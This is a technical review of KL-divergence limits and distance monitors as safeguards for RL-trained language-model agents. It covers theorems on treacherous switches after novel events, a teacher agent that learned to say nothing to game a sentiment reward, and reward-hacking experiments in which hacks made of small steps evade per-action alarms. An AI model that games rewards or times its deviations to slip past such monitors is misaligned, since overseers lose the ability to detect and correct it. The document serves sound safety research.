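The main theorem is about Solomonoff induction, an idealised imitator. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives each a starting weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, with length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the data so far and takes the weighted average of their predictions. The agent's history is one long sequence of actions and observations, and people chose the early actions.

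An *event* $E$ is any condition on the history, such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House". Its complexity $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that checks for it. The proof is about events that have never happened before.

Take any program that predicts people well, and write a modified version that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pursues some goal $U$ almost as well as possible. The modification adds at most

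$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(n)+d$$

bits. Here $n$ is a number that tells the program when its search has found a good enough policy, and $d$ is a constant for the code that does the searching. The modified program therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between them.

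When $E$ does happen, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that now predict the pursuit of $U$. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that pursues $U$, and $\xi$ is the imitator, then for every later sequence of actions

$$\xi(\text{actions})\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(\text{actions})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{\pi^*(\text{actions})}{\xi(\text{actions})}\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2$$

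The bound doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the policy could pursue its goal for ten steps or ten million, and the total log-ratio would never exceed 20.8 nats. Most of the log-ratio accumulates early. After a few actions in pursuit of $U$, the imitator shifts its weight to the programs that predicted them. It then assigns high probability to similar actions, so later ones add little to the total.

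The inequality also limits the log-ratio of every sequence, not only the average. Replacing the KL limit with a quantilizer's cap on the largest ratio is therefore not enough, unless the cap is tighter than $2^{\Delta}$. The earlier guarantee for a monitor that stops episodes at a threshold still holds, but its bound is a multiple of the reference model's own probability of harm, which may no longer be tiny after a simple new event.

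A policy can also wait until $E$ happens before deviating from the imitator. KL adds up over time, but copying the imitator adds none, so the agent can keep its whole KL budget until then. This works if the goal doesn't require urgent action.

The theorem shows that the policy can get close to the highest possible reward, but not that the resulting behaviour is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues also assume that in some settings an agent can only get so much reward by dangerous means, such as taking control of its own reward signal. A goal like "make the sum of rewards large" has a very short description, so $K(U)$ gives little protection.

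### Why more training data helps so little

A base model that has learned from more people doesn't necessarily leave less room for this, because the amount of human data doesn't appear in the bound either. The only effect of more data is that more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new one takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life.

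They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it eventually falls below $\log\log\log t$, for example. The proof uses dates as events. An enormous step number can have a very short description, as $10^{100}$ does, so there is always some simple date ahead.

That date may lie far beyond the working life of any agent, so an operator can't conclude from the proof alone that trouble is near. The practical argument is an analogy with self-driving cars, whose developers keep running into road conditions that their huge datasets don't contain. Agents that use new software every week probably also face situations that their training data doesn't cover.

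### How much depends on the idealised learner

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a real base model doesn't hold a modified copy of every predictor in its weights, so the theorem gives no value of $\Delta$ for any actual model. Cohen and colleagues cite an informal argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. If that is right, better base models should be closer to the idealised case.

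Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter (2025), have also defended pure imitation, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They respond to the objection that an imitator might learn to "achieve X optimally" instead of "achieve X as a human would", because the first is a simpler idea. They reply that a predictor has to fit its whole dataset, and that a rule predicting human behaviour in most contexts and optimal behaviour in a few special ones would be a "curiously cumbersome" model of that data.

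This is compatible with the theorem. The cumbersome rule is the modified program, and $\Delta$ is its extra length. If $\Delta$ is 30 bits and the rule has no more weight than the proof guarantees, an imitator that samples its actions will follow the rule about one time in a billion. An RL policy can follow it every time with a KL divergence of only 20.8 nats from the imitator. A base model may therefore be safe to run and still be a poor reference for an agent that optimises against it.

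### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with a chat between a teacher and a student. An RL agent wrote the teacher's lines, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. The reference model was the same base model, so this is one of the few experiments that measure distance from a purely pretrained model.

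They began with the usual penalty on each token but couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. So they built a limit into the policy itself. Each episode had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, and after every token the software subtracted that token's log-ratio from the remaining budget, keeping the same running total that a monitor would.

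The agents with a 20-nat limit learned to say nothing. When the teacher's line was empty, the student's reply tended to be empty too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty lines use very few tokens, so the agents could collect this reward many times before the episode ended. They also changed from double to single line spacing to fit more empty lines in. They used most of their 20 nats on the first few replies, and after that, staying silent added almost nothing to the total. Ten nats weren't enough for the agents to change the spacing or make the silence complete, but they used nearly all of them on switching to silence and had moderate success.

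GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3% of pairs, so rated quality fell as the budget grew. It also rated the base model's teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 10-nat agent's in 71% of pairs, and more so than the 20-nat agent's in 96%.

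If real teachers repeatedly said nothing to a student in one conversation out of 22,000 (about $e^{10}$), an agent that always did so would be 10 nats away from them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers would do this even that often when the student has just written "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the human data, although its budget kept it within 10 nats of the base model.

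That is a guess about the data. Web text also contains blank templates and damaged transcripts, so an empty line after a speaker's name may be more common in training data than in real lessons. If so, Mixtral's prediction matched its data, and the mismatch is between the training text and how people behave. Either way, the operator would have the same problem, because the base model treats the silence as more likely than a person would.

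The evidence is limited in other ways. The team did only seven training runs on one toy task, and discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned to collect much less reward than the others. The experiment also didn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple, since silence just happens to be a simple behaviour that scores well with this classifier. The runs do support the middle of the argument, that an RL agent can push a real base model into a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow, while adding little to the agent's distance from that model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why true performance can fall at moderate distances when agents over-optimise a proxy reward.

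### What a monitor should watch

Average KL per token is the wrong quantity for detecting a switch of this kind. A KL budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages 0.078 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues retrained their agents with the same budgets on episodes of 512 tokens, which halves the average. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. The agents looked closer to the base model per token, but they were at least as far from normal teaching because more of the episode came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL instead of KL per token.

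A monitor can also miss a difference that occurs early. Suppose an agent differs from its base model by 15 nats over its first 20 tokens and by 5 nats over the other 236. The average is 0.75 nats per token in the opening and 0.02 in the rest. A monitor that starts at token 21, or that discards old scores, will measure almost no difference, because the base model predicts the later tokens from a context that includes the odd opening. So an alarm has to stay on after an early spike, even if every later score is low.

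On long tasks, normal variation between episodes would hide a switch that adds 10 or 20 nats to a running total, so a monitor also has to look for spikes within a turn or two. Harmless switches cause spikes too. The teacher's change of line spacing, for example, used up budget just as its silence did. A spike shows the operator when the agent changed its pattern, but someone still has to check what it changed to.

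Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. *Total variation distance* is roughly the amount of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, training makes only reward-optimal actions more likely, even if the reference is the trusted people themselves. A limit on KL at least rules out any action that is impossible under the reference.

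The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69 nats, has a related weakness. If the policy chooses an action 10% of the time and the base model's probability for that action falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the KL divergence rises from 0.37 to 1.75 nats, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only from 0.034 to 0.036.

This applies most directly to agents that train under a KL limit, or whose developers feed a monitor's score back into training, because such training favours switches that incur little penalty. Training without any penalty puts no pressure on an agent to keep its switches small, so they may be easier to see.

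### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a different reference model. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that also keeps many hypotheses about how people behave. Instead of averaging them, it gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks a person to choose.

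Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under one, people continue with the task 90% of the time and delete the folder 10% of the time, while under the other they always continue. The pessimistic imitator continues with probability 0.9, asks for help with probability 0.1, and never deletes the folder on its own. An averaging imitator that gave both hypotheses equal weight would delete the folder 5% of the time, and an RL agent could make deletion more likely.

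If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator $\nu$ never gives an action more probability than the people do. It follows directly that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

A policy that stays within 10 nats of this imitator therefore stays within 10 nats of the people. Pretraining doesn't provide a bound in this direction. A monitor would also benefit, because a low log-ratio against such a reference would be evidence that people might have acted this way. However, the score would be high whenever the hypotheses disagree, even if the action is fine.

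A setting $\alpha$ decides which hypotheses count as plausible. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the chance that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$, so a smaller $\alpha$ is safer but makes the imitator ask for help more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested this with a fictional travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using about half a million hypotheses and $\alpha=10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

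The proofs guarantee much less than that. They show that the probability of asking shrinks over time, because the sum of its cubes is finite. But for the travel agent, the bound on that sum is around $10^{50}$ if all hypotheses start with equal weight. The method also assumes that the true description of the people is among the hypotheses, which the paper concedes is often unrealistic.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pressed the point about the number of questions in the discussion under a forum post by michaelcohen (2021), *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If many wrong hypotheses each imitate people perfectly except at one critical moment, and those moments all differ, the imitator might need a separate question to eliminate each hypothesis. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous one, the number of questions could be on the order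 of $2^{100}$. Cohen replied that a treacherous hypothesis has to compute both what people would do and when to deviate, so the true one should be simpler. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. They didn't settle the question, and whether the method could ever be practical depends on the answer.

No tractable version of the pessimistic imitator existed when Cohen and colleagues recommended it as a reference for RL. One approximation is to train several base models and take the lowest probability among them. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they wouldn't rely on it without a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible hypotheses. Models trained on the same web text could easily share blind spots.

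### Later work and the cost of staying human-like

The most direct follow-up drops the distance from a human policy. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximises expected reward most of the time but has a trusted mentor to fall back on. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes they could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has, by its own estimate, little to gain from anything new and much to lose. When its expected reward falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions.

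In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, a simple event that has never happened before, which was the loophole in the 2024 theorem, triggers the handover. They prove that if $L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ for a constant $C$, the optimising part of the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor has. Covering events that take ten more bits to describe requires an $L$ about a thousand times larger, and the proven limit on the number of these handovers grows in proportion to $L$. The agent is as uncomputable as Solomonoff induction, and it could build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

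*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a related system, *Scientist AI*, that checks for harm instead of novelty. It could reject an action that is dangerous under some sufficiently plausible reading of a safety specification, even if other readings would not make the action dangerous. This would allow harmless novel actions, but only if the system can recognise harm, which the distance signal was supposed to make unnecessary.

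The main objection to this family of methods is that they block harmless novelty. People can often recognise a good result, such as a cured disease, without being able to work out the steps to it, and some of those steps may be ones no person would take, like move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent can't reach outcomes that require more skill than its mentors have. Cohen and colleagues similarly expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best under any KL limit that rules out radically inhuman behaviour.

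The arithmetic of KL suggests what "decently" could mean. The formula for best-of-$n$ sampling shows that a budget of 10 nats is enough to pick the best of about 60,000 attempts by the reference model, which could be far better than ordinary human work. But an agent with that budget can succeed every time only at tasks where the reference model succeeds at least once in 22,000 attempts. The same 10 nats were enough to move Mixtral's teacher much of the way toward saying nothing, so a budget small enough to prevent that would also rule out many of the rare successes.

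## Training experiments: does distance grow when true performance falls?

A KL budget keeps an agent near its reference model, but only experiments can show how near it has to stay. Researchers study this by training a model on a flawed reward and tracking its real performance with a better measure not used in training. If real performance fell only beyond some fixed distance, an operator would have a good reason to set an alarm at that distance.

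### A gold model and its proxies

Human judgement is too expensive to collect throughout a long training run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. They measured distance from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model rather than the base model, so the distances exclude changes from fine-tuning on demonstrations.

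With both RL and best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the team fitted these curves to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-$n$ curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL at which it peaks, and the RL curve does so at about 7.4 times. The RL formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues don't trust it for very small distances.

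The upper limit that Mroueh proved for the KL of best-of-$n$ sampling is its exact value if no two responses tie. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. Picking the best of $n$ makes that response $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, and $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ over the winners. The average log-ratio is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

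For $n=1{,}000$ this gives 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ curve after seeing data up to that point. The curve still fitted when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's errors were independent of the gold score and both followed bell curves, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never drop. Gao and colleagues mostly blame responses unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This is encouraging for a distance monitor, because distance from the reference should give some indication of how unfamiliar the responses have become.

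However, the distance also grows while the model is improving. It rose almost steadily throughout these RL runs, so a reading of 20 nats doesn't show whether the gold score is still climbing or already falling. The KL at which the gold score peaks depends on the reward model. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which puts the peak at a higher KL. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one of 1.2 billion.

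Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of gold rewards, and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the data, so 500 times as many comparisons justify about 6 more nats. In the experiments, the highest gold score did grow roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted nearly as well. These experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted samples instead of RL training.

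The safe distance therefore depends partly on the reward model used in training. Two agents could both be 8 nats from the same reference, with one still improving and the other well past its peak, because the first was trained with a better reward model.

### Equal KL, unequal damage

RL needed a far larger KL than best-of-$n$ sampling to produce the same improvement or the same amount of damage. Best-of-$n$ only chooses among responses generated by the reference model, so its KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. Each RL step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and without a penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

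Some of that movement is unrelated to the reward. A change in wording can add KL without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, RL and best-of-$n$ looked much more alike. An operator who has calibrated an alarm threshold on one training method therefore can't assume that it suits another.

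The curves also average over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can be quite different. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| $n$ | KL of the sampling method | Answer with the highest proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | a sponge | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | a tornado | −0.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | a tornado | −0.34 |
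| 30,000 | 9.3 nats | a pothole | 0.55 |

Quality fell and then recovered as the distance grew. The gold model also scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so its scores are not a perfect measure of quality either. The smooth average curve doesn't help much with a single case like this one.

### What the KL penalty changed

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to RL, the gold score still depended only on the distance the policy reached. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as if they had stopped training early. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but not measurably the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

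Stopping early is still useful if someone knows where the peak is. But the penalty did not steer the policy towards better responses at the same distance. This may be because the ideal policy under the penalty is the reference model reweighted by proxy reward. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, only their proxy rewards determine which one the ideal policy favours, as *GARDO* (2025) points out for image generators. The penalty holds back a bad output only to the extent that it is already unlikely under the reference model.

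Later experiments mostly agree. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same RL curve fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to exploit the language model that judged its responses. The reward hacking was similar for penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

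The penalty can do harm when training would otherwise reduce hacking. In one RLVR experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with a light penalty kept the share of hacks about 10 percentage points below what filtering the base model's successes would give. A stronger penalty removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Staying close to the base model helps only if its mix of honest and hacked successes is better than the one training would reach.

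### Proxies that hold only near the base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of distance from familiar behaviour. The familiar behaviour is a "base policy", which can be any trusted starting behaviour, not necessarily a pretrained language model. A proxy reward is *$r$-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the situations and actions that the base policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition allows the proxy to be very wrong in situations the base policy rarely reaches.

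The distribution of situations and actions that a policy reaches is its *occupancy measure*:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\right]$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ is an action, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's action distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to actions in a given state. Two policies can have similar action distributions and still reach very different states.

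Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments:

- **Traffic.** RL controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. The hack is to park on the on-ramp forever, which keeps the highway fast and traps everyone behind.
- **Glucose.** The agent doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
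- **Pandemic.** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.
- **Chat.** A language model with 1.4 billion parameters learns from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and one with 8 billion parameters supplies the true score.

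In the traffic environment, the base policy imitates a model of human driving. In the glucose environment, it imitates a standard insulin controller, and in the chat environment, it is a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. In all five environments, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and RL without a penalty reduced the true reward below the base policy's level.

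### A lower bound on true reward

The main theorem uses the chi-squared divergence, the average ratio of the two occupancy measures minus 1:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}\right]-1$$

It equals $e^{D_2}-1$, where $D_2$ is the Rényi divergence at $\alpha=2$. Write $J(\pi,R)$ for the average true reward of policy $\pi$, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy $\pi_0$. Then

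$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain then has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another occupancy measure can raise the average of that part by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from a gain in true reward.

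Suppose $r=0.8$ and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. At $\chi^2=1$, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. At $\chi^2=4$, it could have fallen by as much as a quarter of a standard deviation. The bound requires only finite variances, so it also covers many of the heavy-tailed errors for which a KL limit provides no guarantee.

If the agent reaches a single state that the base policy never reaches, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Calculating $r$ also requires the true reward, which the developer doesn't have. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that some tasks have a policy that is better on both rewards, but the bound can never confirm the improvement.

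They also prove that no penalty on the average distance between action distributions gives a similar guarantee, for KL or any related divergence. In their counterexample, an agent can slip from a good state into a bad one that it can't leave. Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and the trained policy has a 2% chance. In the good state, the two policies are only about 0.004 nats apart at each step. Within 100 steps, the trained agent slips 87% of the time, compared with 63% for the base policy. The log-ratio of the slip is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, which is too small for any practical alarm to flag.

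### Normal doses, abnormal glucose

The same problem appears in a realistic glucose simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues plot a policy whose insulin doses stay close to the base policy's at each step, but it chooses slightly smaller doses a little more often because insulin costs money. The small reductions add up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends far outside the healthy range. An alarm that checked each dose separately would have little to detect, but a simple alarm on the glucose reading would go off.

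Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies with penalties on either the action distribution or the occupancy measure, using both KL and chi-squared divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Rewards for glucose and traffic are in thousands, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | State-action chi-squared |
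|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the glucose environment, the action KL penalty prevented the collapse in true performance, but none of the 14 strengths tested improved on the base policy. Penalising the state-action occupancy measure closed most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4. Almost all of that gain came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, because an occupancy penalty with plain KL already reached −48.9.

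In traffic, the action KL penalty did nearly as well as the occupancy penalty. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the car's actions in this hack are probably unusual in themselves. In the pandemic environment, even with the best occupancy penalty, the policy scored only −10.24, compared with −2.65 for a policy trained on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains the general difficulty, which is that a policy kept close to a mediocre reference will also be mediocre.

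The occupancy results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer could not do. In the glucose environment, only three of the seven strengths for the state-action chi-squared penalty beat the base policy, and the weakest penalty left the true reward at −164.0.

In chat, the two kinds of distance are the same, so the experiment compares only KL and chi-squared. KL counts a log-ratio of 5 as about 5, while chi-squared counts it as about 148, so a few extreme responses increase the chi-squared penalty far more. The median scores were close, but chi-squared was more reliable. GPT-4o-mini preferred the five models trained with the chi-squared penalty to the SFT model in 52% to 54% of comparisons. For the five trained with the KL penalty, the range was 12% to 54%,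 because one run had ended in reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the Rényi divergence gave a similar result.

### Estimating occupancy distance

Computing an occupancy ratio exactly would mean adding up every route to a state. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell the two policies' data apart. They collect episodes from both policies and fit a score $d(s,a)$:

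$$\min_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\ln(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\!\left[\ln(1+e^{d(s,a)})\right]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d(s,a)=\ln\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

If the discriminator gives a 90% probability that a state and action came from the trained policy, the ratio is 9 and the score $d$ is ln 9, or about 2.2. Averaging $e^{d}-1$ over the trained policy's episodes estimates the chi-squared divergence. Each round of training updates the discriminator, subtracts a penalty based on $e^d$ from the reward, and then updates the policy. In the glucose environment, the scores closely matched the exact log-ratios. Because $e^d$ can become very large, the team had to clip the penalty and exclude the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence.

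A discriminator could also score a live agent, and it could respond to an abnormal glucose reading that wouldn't show up in the log-ratio of the next dose. Training one for a language-model agent would require many runs of the reference model on the same tasks. A purely pretrained model that can't use the tools would rarely make much progress on them, so the discriminator might learn to flag any competent work.

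### Why chat hides the difference

In single-turn chat, the prompt comes from a dataset and the response ends the episode. The policy can't influence which prompts it receives, so the distance between action distributions is the same as the distance between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for KL this also holds when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect the two distances to differ once agents take many turns or use tools.

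Whether the occupancy KL and the action KL differ depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the agent's full transcript, the probabilities of the tool replies cancel, and the occupancy KL still equals the sum of the action KLs, with later steps discounted. The two distances can differ if the state describes the world instead, such as which files are on the disk, because many transcripts lead to the same files. Grouping those transcripts can only lower the KL, since it removes differences in wording that don't affect the files and keeps differences in what happens to them. This could remove a lot of noise for the command-line agents that Zhu and colleagues scored, because much of the 228 nats probably comes from wording.

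### A training constraint is not an alarm

Gao and colleagues, like Laidlaw and colleagues, changed or measured the distance of whole policies and looked at average reward. Neither group set an alarm, flagged single actions or counted false positives. Training under a penalty favours hacks that incur little of it, so a penalty on actions encourages hacks made of small steps, such as slightly reduced insulin doses. These are the hardest hacks for an alarm on single actions to detect.

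A penalty can also fail where an alarm would succeed. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in several gridworlds: a safe starting policy, a hacking policy, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no strength of occupancy penalty ranked the good policy above both of the others. In a hypothetical case, the proxy rewards are 10 for the safe policy, 20 for the hack and 14 for the good policy, and the hack is 4 units from the safe policy while the good policy is 2 units away. The penalty must be below 2 per unit for the good policy to score higher than the safe one, but above 3 for it to score higher than the hack, so no penalty works. An alarm set at a distance of 3 would flag the hack and not the good policy.

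If the hack is closer to the safe policy than the good policy is, both the penalty and the alarm fail. The gridworld analysis reports how often a suitable penalty exists, but this frequency doesn't distinguish these two kinds of failure. Measuring how much the distances of harmful and harmless improvements overlap would be more useful for a monitor.

Except in chat, these occupancy experiments used small networks in simulators, so applying their results to tool-using language models is an extrapolation. Such agents can hack in ways that a chat model can't, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests and tampering with logs among them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures exploits by language-model agents on multi-step tasks such as processing data and reconstructing files, and compares sibling models to study the role of RL.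 Recording each episode's log-ratio and the state of its files in such a comparison would test which kind of distance, if either, separates exploits from honest work.

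## Measurements: how far reinforcement learning moves models

To calibrate a distance alarm, an operator needs to know how far ordinary, successful RL moves a model. Most of the measurements below come from RLVR on mathematics problems, where the model writes one long answer and uses no tools. This setting is quite different from an agent's work, but several of the studies ran RL directly on a pretrained model, so they do measure distance from a base model.

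### Most tokens barely change

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it. One was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly cautious recipe, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger updates. Each trained model answered problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. At every token, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the trained model's next-token distribution and the base model's.

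The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average it was highest near the start of an answer, where the model settles on an approach, and it rose a little again near the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Individual answers varied a lot, and large divergences could occur anywhere. Token identity predicted divergence poorly. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the divergence was low at most of its occurrences.

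SFT of the same base model changed many more positions, throughout the answer. If developers fine-tune an agent on demonstrations before RL, much of its distance from the base model may therefore come from the demonstrations.

Even a "high" divergence can reflect a modest change. The team set the threshold at 0.1, and moving a two-way choice from 50–50 to 90–10 is enough to exceed it. The favoured token then has a surprisal of only 0.7 nats under the base model and a log-ratio of 0.6, both far too low to trigger any practical single-token alarm. At DAPO's high-divergence positions, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. The base model gave that top choice a probability below 1% in only about 5% of cases for DAPO and almost never for SimpleRL.

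At most 17% of DAPO's positions can be high-divergence, so these unlikely top choices make up less than 1% of all tokens. A 3,600-token answer could still contain about 30 of them, so an alarm triggered by the highest single-token surprisal could easily go off during a correct solution.

### A few tokens carry the gains

The team also swapped tokens between the models. In one version, the base model wrote the answer, but the RL model chose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the other, the roles were reversed. The table shows results for AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed a token.

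| RL recipe | Main writer | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | RL model | 29 (5%) | 26% | about 8% |
| DAPO | base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | RL model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | about 8% |

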